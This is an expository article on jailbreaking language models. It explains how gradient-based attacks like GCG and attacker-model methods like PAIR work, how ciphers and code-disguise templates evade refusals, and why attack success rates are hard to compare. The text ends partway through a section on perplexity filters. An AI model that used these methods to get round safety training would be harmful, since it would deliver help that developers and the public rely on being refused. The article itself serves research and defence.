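# Unreadable Optimised Jailbreaks and Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts in AI Red Teaming

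## The two kinds of adversarial prompt

Red teaming is testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work consists of looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. These inputs can be readable or unreadable. A readable prompt is worded so that a person can understand it. It may tell a story, claim an authority the writer does not have, or ask the model to play a character without scruples. An unreadable prompt contains a string of word fragments and punctuation with no evident meaning to a person, usually produced by a computer search. Researchers summarise the results for both kinds with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts the attack as a success.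 They often report the two rates side by side, although the rates may not measure the same thing.

### Refusal training, tokens and access

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for each token that could come next in a sequence. The surrounding software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model that has learned only from internet text will continue harmful text as it would any other text, so developers add another stage of training.

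A common method for that stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which people see two candidate replies and pick the more harmful one. A separate preference model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce replies that get good scores from the preference model. The resulting model usually declines recognisably harmful requests. But the training examples are conversations in ordinary language, so they don't establish how the model will behave on input that barely resembles language.

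How an attacker can search for a jailbreak depends on their access to the model. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the probability of a given output. An attacker with grey-box access sees the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, but no gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the replies. An attack that optimises the input against gradients or output probabilities is a model-level attack. Anyone can have white-box access to an openly released model such as Meta's Llama 2, while outsiders normally have only black-box access to a commercial one. They can still find a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one, and if it works there,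 researchers call this transfer.

### Red teaming in ordinary language

Before 2023, red teaming of language models mostly meant people talking to them. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get an assistant to say harmful things in open-ended conversations on topics of their choice. After each turn, the workers saw two replies and marked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Of the four types, only models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger.

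The results of a human test also depend heavily on who does the testing. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The released dataset also lacks role-play attacks, which Anthropic's own staff found informally to work on the RLHF model. Ganguli and colleagues knew of research in which a program learns adversarial inputs, but they set it aside because those inputs often looked arbitrary and unintelligible, which made them a different kind of attack.

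*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model instead of people to write test questions in ordinary language. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions written without feedback from the target drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. At the weakest penalty, the rate rose above 40%, but the questions covered a narrower range. The model had settled on one line of questioning that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

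Perez and colleagues said they wanted test cases in well-formed language so that these would represent failures users might run into. They contrasted them with the "nonsensical character sequences" that gradient-based search can find. However, their experiment also shows that a heavily optimised prompt can still be a plain question.

### From adversarial triggers to GCG

A separate body of research studied the nonsensical sequences. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. Their search needed white-box access. It started with a placeholder, such as one word repeated, then repeatedly used gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the model closer to the target output and swapped them in. Adding three words to the start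 of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A six-token trigger led the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked at a similar rate on a version three times the size, which had not been used in the search.

Some of the triggers were informative. In a task where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, adding the single word "nobody" before the second sentence changed almost every correct "follows" to "contradicts". "Nobody" was also the word most closely tied to contradiction in the training data, so the search had shown that the model relied on a crude word association. The GPT-2 triggers were nonsense, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged, and they hoped that later work would find grammatical ones. A later project,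 *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), attributes the nonsense to the update rule, which changes each token separately.

These triggers were not jailbreaks, because GPT-2 had no refusal training. Once developers began training models to refuse, automatic searches against them mostly failed until Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a block of tokens, called a suffix, which it alters to make the reply begin with a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues did not target a complete harmful answer, because many different answers would do and because they wanted one suffix to work for many requests. They relied on an earlier observation that a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue.

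Write r for the request, s for the suffix and y for the affirmative opening, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss, the quantity that the program tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the opening:

L(s) = −log p(y | r, s) = −[log p(y₁ | r, s) + log p(y₂ | r, s, y₁) + …]

Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn. Their product is 0.01, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 4.6. A change to the suffix that raises the product to 0.05 lowers the loss to about 3.0, so it counts as progress.

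The GCG search starts from an arbitrary suffix. For every position in the suffix, the program uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each alternative token would lower the loss, and shortlists the most promising replacements. It then picks a random batch of candidates, each differing from the current suffix by one token, and runs the model on all of them to compute the exact loss. The best candidate becomes the new suffix, and the cycle repeats. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient scores are used only to propose replacements, and the full loss is used to choose between them. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in nearly the same way but fixed in advance which position it would change at each step. Searching over all positions made a surprisingly large difference. When the task was to force the open model Vicuna-7B to produce an exact harmful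 string, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings and AutoPrompt for 25%.

With a new suffix for each request, GCG got Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 56 of 100. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones. When an attack counted as successful if any of four suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These models are all long out of date, but researchers still build on GCG. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents devise new attack algorithms, counts more than 30 descendants of GCG, and Xiao and colleagues still use it as a baseline to improve on.

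### Why the objective is indifferent to meaning

The loss uses the suffix only as a condition on the reply, so it does not measure how probable the suffix is as English or whether it relates to the request. Two suffixes that make the affirmative opening equally likely have the same loss, even if one is a polite sentence and the other is gibberish. Gibberish is also far more common, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. Changing one token at a time probably makes readable suffixes even harder to find, because turning one grammatical phrase into another often takes several changes at once, and a greedy search rejects the intermediate versions unless they also lower the loss.

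A researcher who wants readable suffixes can put the missing term in. Paulus and colleagues minimise a sum of two parts, which in the notation above is

−log p(y | r, s) − λ log q(s | r)

where q is the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the suffix as a continuation of the request, and the weight λ sets how much fluency counts. (They also give extra weight to the first tokens of the opening.) GCG is in effect the case where λ is zero. The suffixes that come out of the fuller objective look like something a person might add, for instance a phrase that presents the request as part of a lecture.

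GCG usually finds unreadable suffixes, but its objective doesn't require them to be unreadable. Zou and colleagues noticed that one suffix contained a fragment that read like an instruction about how to begin the reply, which is roughly what the loss rewards. Suffixes optimised on several requests and several models at once seemed to have more of this structure.

The loss is also only a proxy for what an attacker wants. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak. Many suffixes that GCG discards succeed against the target despite having a higher loss than the one it keeps. The paper attributes the success of gibberish suffixes to refusal training that largely overlooks them, because people cannot write them by hand and the teams that gather training examples concentrate on undesirable behaviour in natural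 language. Zou and colleagues had made a similar point in 2023, writing that most alignment training prepares a model for "natural" attacks by people. They thought this sensible, since such attacks were the main ones in practice. If this explanation is right, an unreadable suffix tests how far a refusal extends beyond the kind of text used in training, while a persuasive story tests whether the refusal holds on text that training was supposed to cover. The explanation is a hypothesis, and a success rate alone cannot confirm it.

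### PAIR and the attacker model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced a very different method a few months after GCG. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, uses one language model to attack another and needs only black-box access to the target. The attacker model receives a harmful objective and general guidance on persuasion, then writes a candidate prompt. The target replies, and a judge, which is also a model in the main experiments, decides whether the reply amounts to a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and rewrites the request.

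PAIR ran 30 such conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. GCG ran 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or about 256,000 queries. PAIR used far fewer queries, but the units differ. A GCG query is one pass through a local copy of the model, while a PAIR query is a full exchange with the target that also uses an attacker model and a judge.

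PAIR is also an optimiser. It tries candidate prompts, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Its formal goal is to find a prompt whose reply the judge accepts as a jailbreak. Neither that goal nor GCG's loss includes readability. PAIR's prompts are readable because they come from a language model that has learned from human writing and is instructed to persuade, whereas GCG draws its candidates from the whole vocabulary, position by position. But a language model can also produce unreadable prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained one on successful GCG suffixes, and it generates new gibberish in seconds.

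### Two separate questions

Chao and colleagues divided jailbreaks into "prompt-level" attacks, which are meaningful and resemble social engineering, and "token-level" attacks, which optimise the input tokens and are often uninterpretable. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses these terms and adds that either people or language models may write prompt-level attacks. But each term combines two properties, whether a person can read the prompt and whether a search produced it. Separating these properties gives four kinds of prompt.

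| | A person can read it | A person cannot read it as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | Personas, role play, the crowdworkers' conversations in Ganguli and colleagues | Requests in a cipher or other encoding |
| **Found by optimisation** | PAIR, AdvPrompter, AutoDAN, the reinforcement-learning attacker in Perez and colleagues | GCG and its descendants, the GPT-2 triggers in Wallace and colleagues |

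All four cells are in current use. *TERM* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, tests it against seven families of attack, among them a hand-written persona, a cipher, AutoDAN and GCG, which is one for each cell. (Two methods go by the name AutoDAN, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues. Both optimise readable text.)

The usual contrast, between human red teamers or a list of hand-written jailbreaks and GCG, compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it changes both readability and optimisation at once. If GCG has the higher success rate, the model may handle gibberish badly, or it may equally be that a search with 256,000 tries against one particular model will beat any fixed list of prompts, readable or not. Isolating the effect of readability requires comparing optimised readable prompts with optimised unreadable ones. The effect of optimisation can be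 tested with readable prompts alone, by varying how they are produced. In a rough example of this second test, Chao and colleagues found that on GPT-4, PAIR succeeded for 48% of requests, while ten popular hand-written templates succeeded for 3% on average. Readability cannot explain that gap, because both kinds of prompt are readable. The comparison is imperfect, as Chao and colleagues acknowledge, and it sets the best of up to 90 tries against an average over ten templates.

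Enciphered requests, in the top right cell, get the least attention. They look like noise but have a definite meaning, and the attack depends on the model recovering that meaning and acting on it. A GCG suffix generally has no such meaning. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text, which a language model rates as improbable, may stop both, but a model vulnerable to one is not necessarily vulnerable to the other. The questions that Perez and colleagues generated without feedback from the target model don't fit anywhere in the table, because they were neither written by a person nor shaped by a search.

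Readability is also a matter of degree. Kumar and colleagues found that the suffixes AdvPrompter produced against Llama-2-7B-Chat could still look unnatural, despite the fluency term. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) applies a stricter test, calling a jailbreak "semantic" only if it is fluent text of ordinary perplexity and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would stop it working. A fluent suffix on a harmful request can meet the first condition but fail the second. Yet a diagram in the same study groups PAIR with GCG under token-level jailbreaks, although PAIR's prompts are whole passages of ordinary prose. The label there means that a machine generated the prompt, rather than that the prompt contains odd tokens.

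Attacks also differ in how much access to the target model they need, and this third distinction does not match the other two. GCG needs white-box access and produces gibberish. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes a genetic search by Lapid and colleagues that also produces unreadable text but needs only black-box access. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN uses the target's gradients and produces readable text. A gibberish prompt is therefore not evidence that its author needed white-box access.

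Many comparisons of these methods use two shared sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and about 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and tests 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences.

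Comparing the two kinds of prompt means considering what each test requires in access, computing and human effort, what it covers, and what its success rate means. A GCG run needs the model's weights and a great many evaluations, PAIR needs two additional models, and a crowdworker may need only an idea. Both people and automated methods can leave gaps in coverage. Several hundred people never thought to ask for malicious code, and a reinforcement learner repeatedly generated questions about invisibility. Reported success rates can also differ widely between papers. For GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56%, while Chao and colleagues, using a different set of requests and a different judge, reported 2%.

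## What an attack success rate estimates

GCG's two reported success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 56% and 2%, each come from one experiment, with one list of requests and one judge. They conflict only if readers treat both as measurements of the same thing, such as how effective GCG is against Llama 2, as readers usually do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is justified. It draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

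### The quantity behind the percentage

They start with a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who calls the new treatment better also assumes that they estimate survival rates in a wider population that includes future patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. The doctor also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, which may be wrong if the treatment has severe side effects. A team that measures success rates of 65% and 40% for two jailbreaks and calls the first one better relies on the same two assumptions.

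For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds. It has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the claim is about, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. Let r be a request drawn at random from the relevant distribution, a(r) the adversarial prompt that the attack makes from it, and M(a(r)) the model's reply. Let S equal 1 if the reply really is a success for the attacker and 0 if it is not. If the attacker gets one reply per request, the estimand is

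α = P[S(M(a(r)), r) = 1]

Nobody who runs an experiment has access to S or to the whole distribution. They have a judge J, which approximates S, and a list of n requests, and they calculate

ASR = (1/n) × [J(M(a(r₁)), r₁) + … + J(M(a(rₙ)), rₙ)]

The term "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because it usually means the share of requests for which an attack succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed. If an attacker makes fifty attempts at one request and succeeds once, that request normally counts as a success, although 98% of the attempts failed. An experimenter can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts, without improving the attack.

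Two success rates support a claim about which attack or model is better if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to measure, would itself be good evidence for the claim. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its estimand. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not help. Measurement validity fails if, for example, the list of requests includes harmless ones, or if the judge makes more mistakes on replies to one attack than to another. A more basic mistake is to choose an estimand that has nothing to do with safety, as a study would if it defined harmful behaviour as using the word "hibiscus", even if it measured this perfectly.

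Using the same procedure on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a fair comparison of English and French needs a common definition of toxicity but different tests. GCG and a human red teamer cannot follow the same procedure, but their success rates can still be compared if both estimate the same kind of quantity.

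### One reply against the best of 392

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues is a comparison between GCG and a method called Generation Exploitation. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Generation Exploitation sends the plain request, without an adversarial string, and varies the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. For each request, the researchers generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated that one. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and generated a single reply with the final suffix.

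So the figure of 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often one reply does. (The scoring model makes little difference. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge choose among the replies directly, the rate was only modestly higher.) If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

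1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A request that the model complies with once in a hundred replies will almost always count as broken under the rule used for Generation Exploitation, but almost never under the rule used for GCG. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for 90 attempts, which was also PAIR's maximum budget, and get about 60%. The formula doesn't describe PAIR, whose attempts are not independent, but it does show how often a budget of that size can succeed through repeated sampling alone.

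Chouldechova and colleagues say a more coherent comparison would test 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG passes through and count a request as broken if any of them works. GCG's rate would probably rise, because Kumar and colleagues found that many of the suffixes it discards also succeed. Nobody can tell from the published numbers how far it would rise, or therefore which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 replies from each of the 49 settings for 100 requests. On the 13B model, the one-reply success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting. The best-of-49 rate, however, climbed with the temperature, a setting that makes the software pick improbable tokens more often. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it also lifted others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly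 cancel in an average. They do not cancel in a best-of-K rate, because a small chance repeated 49 times becomes a large one. (On the 7B model the one-reply rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves may have some effect there.)

An average success rate at one attempt is not enough to predict the rate at many. Suppose one attack has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the request, while another always works on a fifth of requests and never on the rest. Both score 20% with one attempt per request. With ten attempts, the first reaches 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, while the second stays at 20%.

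Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, here called u and v. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

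ASR(N) ≈ 1 − c × N⁻ᵘ

where c depends on u and v. The parameter u reflects how many requests have a chance close to zero. When there are many of them, u is small and extra attempts help slowly. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. In one of their experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the characters of a request did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM at one attempt and had overtaken it by 15. The method assumes independent attempts, which suits random changes better than it suits an attacker who learns from each refusal.

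### Repeating the plain request

If repetition alone can produce a high success rate, an attack that gets many attempts needs to be compared with a baseline that gets equally many. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but scored each unaltered request on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak on this model and less than 60% for most of the others.

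The figures of 83% and 88% come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two to agree on most replies. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. The larger problem, which Chouldechova and colleagues point out, is the requests themselves. Even with a single reply and no jailbreak, Chu and colleagues recorded success rates from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Either these models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. The list includes questions about tips for using adult dating apps and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and answering them would not break the providers' rules under any reasonable reading.

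The ten requests under "political activities" show the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with the OpenAI policy the list was meant to reflect and found that compliance would clearly violate the policy in one case and clearly not violate it in two, with the other seven borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign scripts, without giving it enough detail to do so. A model can truthfully answer "yes" to these without writing a script. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. These requests can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were failing to follow an explicit ban, which they based on a success rate above 80% in this category.

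The objection also weakens the 83% baseline, which rests on the same 160 requests. The baseline shows that repetition can nearly match the best jailbreak's score on that benchmark, but not that repetition obtains harmful help 83% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using 50 requests from AdvBench, most of them plainly harmful. They sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100, the success rate was 50% when a model scored the replies using a detailed guide, and about 42% on the researchers' own informal reading. A rule that looks only for refusal phrases gave 100%. The model is old and the sample is small, but this is better evidence that repetition matters, because the requests are mostly harmful and the temperature is ordinary.

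The choice of requests also affects comparisons between types of harm. If attacks on a model succeed more often for adult content than for crime, the adult requests may be easier to comply with, since nobody has calibrated the two sets for difficulty. Comparisons between the two kinds of prompt have a similar problem when people choose their own goals, as the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues did, because GCG is run on a list the researcher supplies. Part of any difference in success rate may then come from the requests.

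### What counts as one attempt

The problem with best-of-K rates is worse when comparing readable and unreadable prompts, because the attackers' effort comes in different units. The version of GCG that Nguyen and colleagues ran used 128,000 evaluations of the model to produce one suffix, and the judge scored one reply to it. A person might send a few dozen messages, reading each answer before writing the next. The person made several dozen attempts whether we count scored replies or every time the model processes a candidate prompt, but GCG made one attempt by the first count and more than a hundred thousand by the second.

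Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they estimate different things. GCG's one-reply rate estimates how often the output of a finished search works when someone sends it once, while the rate for a persistent person estimates how often someone who keeps trying eventually succeeds. A reader who sees 31% beside 60% in a table cannot tell whether people are better attackers than GCG or whether the judge scored more of their attempts.

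One way to compare attacks is to count the arithmetic operations each uses, as *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) does. Every step of an attack includes a reply from the target model and a verdict from the judge. In the paper's version of GCG, each step also includes a gradient calculation and 128 candidate evaluations. PAIR adds only a rewrite by the attacker model, and a third attack, which picks from eight ready-made templates, mostly readable ones such as role play, adds nothing. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the average computing per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half the requests was 399.7 trillion operations for GCG, 38.9 trillion for PAIR and 22.8 trillion for the templates. After the same number of steps, then, GCG had used far more computing than either of the others.

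These figures cover only short GCG runs, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps and GCG normally runs for hundreds. A longer run might succeed on requests where the templates never would. The measure also counts only computing, so it leaves out the work of inventing the templates. It would miss most of a human red teamer's effort too, since typing a message uses next to no computing, however many hours of thought went into it.

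He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give other reasons not to count operations. Outsiders cannot calculate how many operations a closed commercial model uses to produce a reply. Attackers also cannot freely trade one resource for another, since someone with plenty of computing power may still run into a provider's rate limits, or lose their account after sending too many suspicious requests. *Fair ASR* therefore counts target calls, meaning replies from the model under attack.

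### Rankings under equal budgets

He and colleagues re-ran 11 black-box attacks, allowing each up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Three use fixed templates or encodings, one makes random changes to the text, and seven use a language model to write or revise prompts. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. Every reply counted as a call, including refusals and replies to warm-up prompts, and an attack stopped at its first success.

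The ranking of the attacks depended on the number of calls allowed. TAP grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, while Best-of-N makes random changes to characters. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 requests from HarmBench, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. The next table shows average success rates across all five targets on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. It includes ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario such as a piece of code, and Rainbow Teaming, which builds up an archive of varied strategies.

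| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

PAIR ranked last of the eight attacks at a budget of one call, third at five and sixth at 100, while ReNeLLM ranked first at every budget. When He and colleagues resampled the HarmBench requests to test how stable the curves were, the overall pattern held, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at some budgets. A lead of four or five points at a single budget is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

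Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna between two readable attacks: DeepInception, a science-fiction template, and a method in which a model repeatedly rephrases the request. When rephrasing had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one reply, rephrasing led by 64% to 32%. When DeepInception had five replies and rephrasing had only one search, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also gave rephrasing fewer starting points, so the number of replies can't explain the whole reversal.

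Simple attacks did well in *Fair ASR*. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that disguise the request as a programming task, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the HarmBench requests with at most eight calls per request. Apart from ReNeLLM, no attack that used a language model did as well, even with 100 calls. Five standard encodings, including Morse code and a Caesar cipher, succeeded on 88.5%. However, *Fair ASR* acknowledges that counting calls to the target model leaves out the work of devising the programming templates.

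They also leave out calls to the attacker model, which He and colleagues track separately. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but made about 17 calls to its attacker model per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and made about seven attacker calls per request. Which method is preferable depends on whether the attacker is short of computing power or worried about a provider noticing.

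*Fair ASR* covers only black-box attacks, which excludes GCG. It shows that budgets change the rankings among those attacks, but it doesn't rank GCG's suffixes against readable prompts. Its counting rule would also be hard to extend to GCG, because a suffix transferred from an open model would count as a single target call, however long the search for it had been. Comparing GCG with human-written prompts requires counting both target calls and operations, since target calls alone favour GCG when suffixes are transferred and operations alone favour people.

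### What a comparable report has to state

An attack also has settings, and most papers publish results for only a few of them. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR against the open model Mistral-7B with three instructions for the attacker model and up to three rounds of revision, which gives nine settings. The best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average setting on about 40%, but 88% of requests succeeded in at least one setting. They also tested an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in it. The best of 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on about 16%, but every request succeeded in at least one. Across both attacks and all the models tested, the best single setting's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests that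 succeeded in at least one setting.

Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings break different requests, and they recommend publishing the best rate, the average and the combined rate together. But the combined rate is also a best-of-K rate, where K is the number of settings. Running one PAIR setting several times would probably raise its rate too, since the attacker model writes different prompts each time. The gap between the combined rate and the single-setting rates therefore reflects both real differences between settings and the larger number of attempts.

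Papers can also use the same term for different aggregation rules. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one prompt breaks, and others for the success rate of the single best prompt. If three templates each break a different third of the requests, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 33% under the second. Zou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity for GCG by reporting the average success rate across suffixes separately from the share of requests that at least one suffix breaks, which they call an "ensemble" rate.

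To make attack success rates comparable, a report has to state the attacker's access, the budget, the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the aggregation rule and the requests used. The following illustrative example gives these details for a GCG suffix and a human red teamer.

| | GCG suffix | Person in a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Weights of the target, or of an open model that stands in for it | Text only |
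| **Budget** | Steps, candidates per step, total computing | Hours, messages, previous experience |
| **Attempts** | Suffixes per request and scored replies per suffix | Conversations per request and scored replies per conversation |
| **Stopping rule** | A fixed number of steps, or the first suffix that works | The first success, a time limit, or when the person gives up |
| **Aggregation** | Final suffix, best suffix or any suffix | Average person, best person or anyone in the group |
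| **Requests** | A fixed list, and whether the search used the same list | Goals that the researcher assigned or the person chose |

Nguyen and colleagues add that researchers should run the plain requests with the same number of attempts and keep the outcome for every request, so that readers can see which requests succeed without any attack. These records matter because readers usually cannot clarify an unclear success rate later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code. The existing logs were not detailed enough for their own case study, so they ran new experiments.

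Their argument applies to red teaming that produces measurements, and they say explicitly that much red teaming does not need to. A red team often tries to find out whether a failure is possible at all, or to discover problems nobody had thought of. For that purpose, a single conversation in which a model gives dangerous help is sufficient evidence, whether the prompt was a story or gibberish, and even if a thousand earlier attempts failed. Those failures matter when someone wants to say how often the attack works or whether another attack works better.

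## Experiments that limit how unreadable a prompt may be

A threat model can limit what an attacker may send, as well as how many tries they get. If a provider rejects text that looks nothing like ordinary writing, a GCG suffix may fail in practice however well it works in the laboratory. Several groups have tested attacks under such a limit, which they nearly always define in terms of perplexity. Their experiments come close to separating the effect of readability from that of optimisation, because some of the attacks search for strange text and others search for fluent text.

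### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)])

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in a text. Text with a perplexity of 10 is about as hard for the model to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens.

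The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. If a phrase contains three word pairs with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, their product is 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. For three rare pairs with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, the product is 10⁻¹⁵, the geometric mean is 10⁻⁵, and the perplexity is 100,000.

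Perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so the same strange string raises the score less when more ordinary text surrounds it. If ten tokens with a perplexity of 100,000 follow a ten-token request with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt scores 1,000. If they follow a 200-token story that also has a perplexity of 10, it scores about 15. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and using the highest score.

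### The first filters

Within weeks of GCG's publication, two groups proposed filtering its prompts by perplexity. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the prompts scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except those that still ended in the row of exclamation marks that the search starts from.

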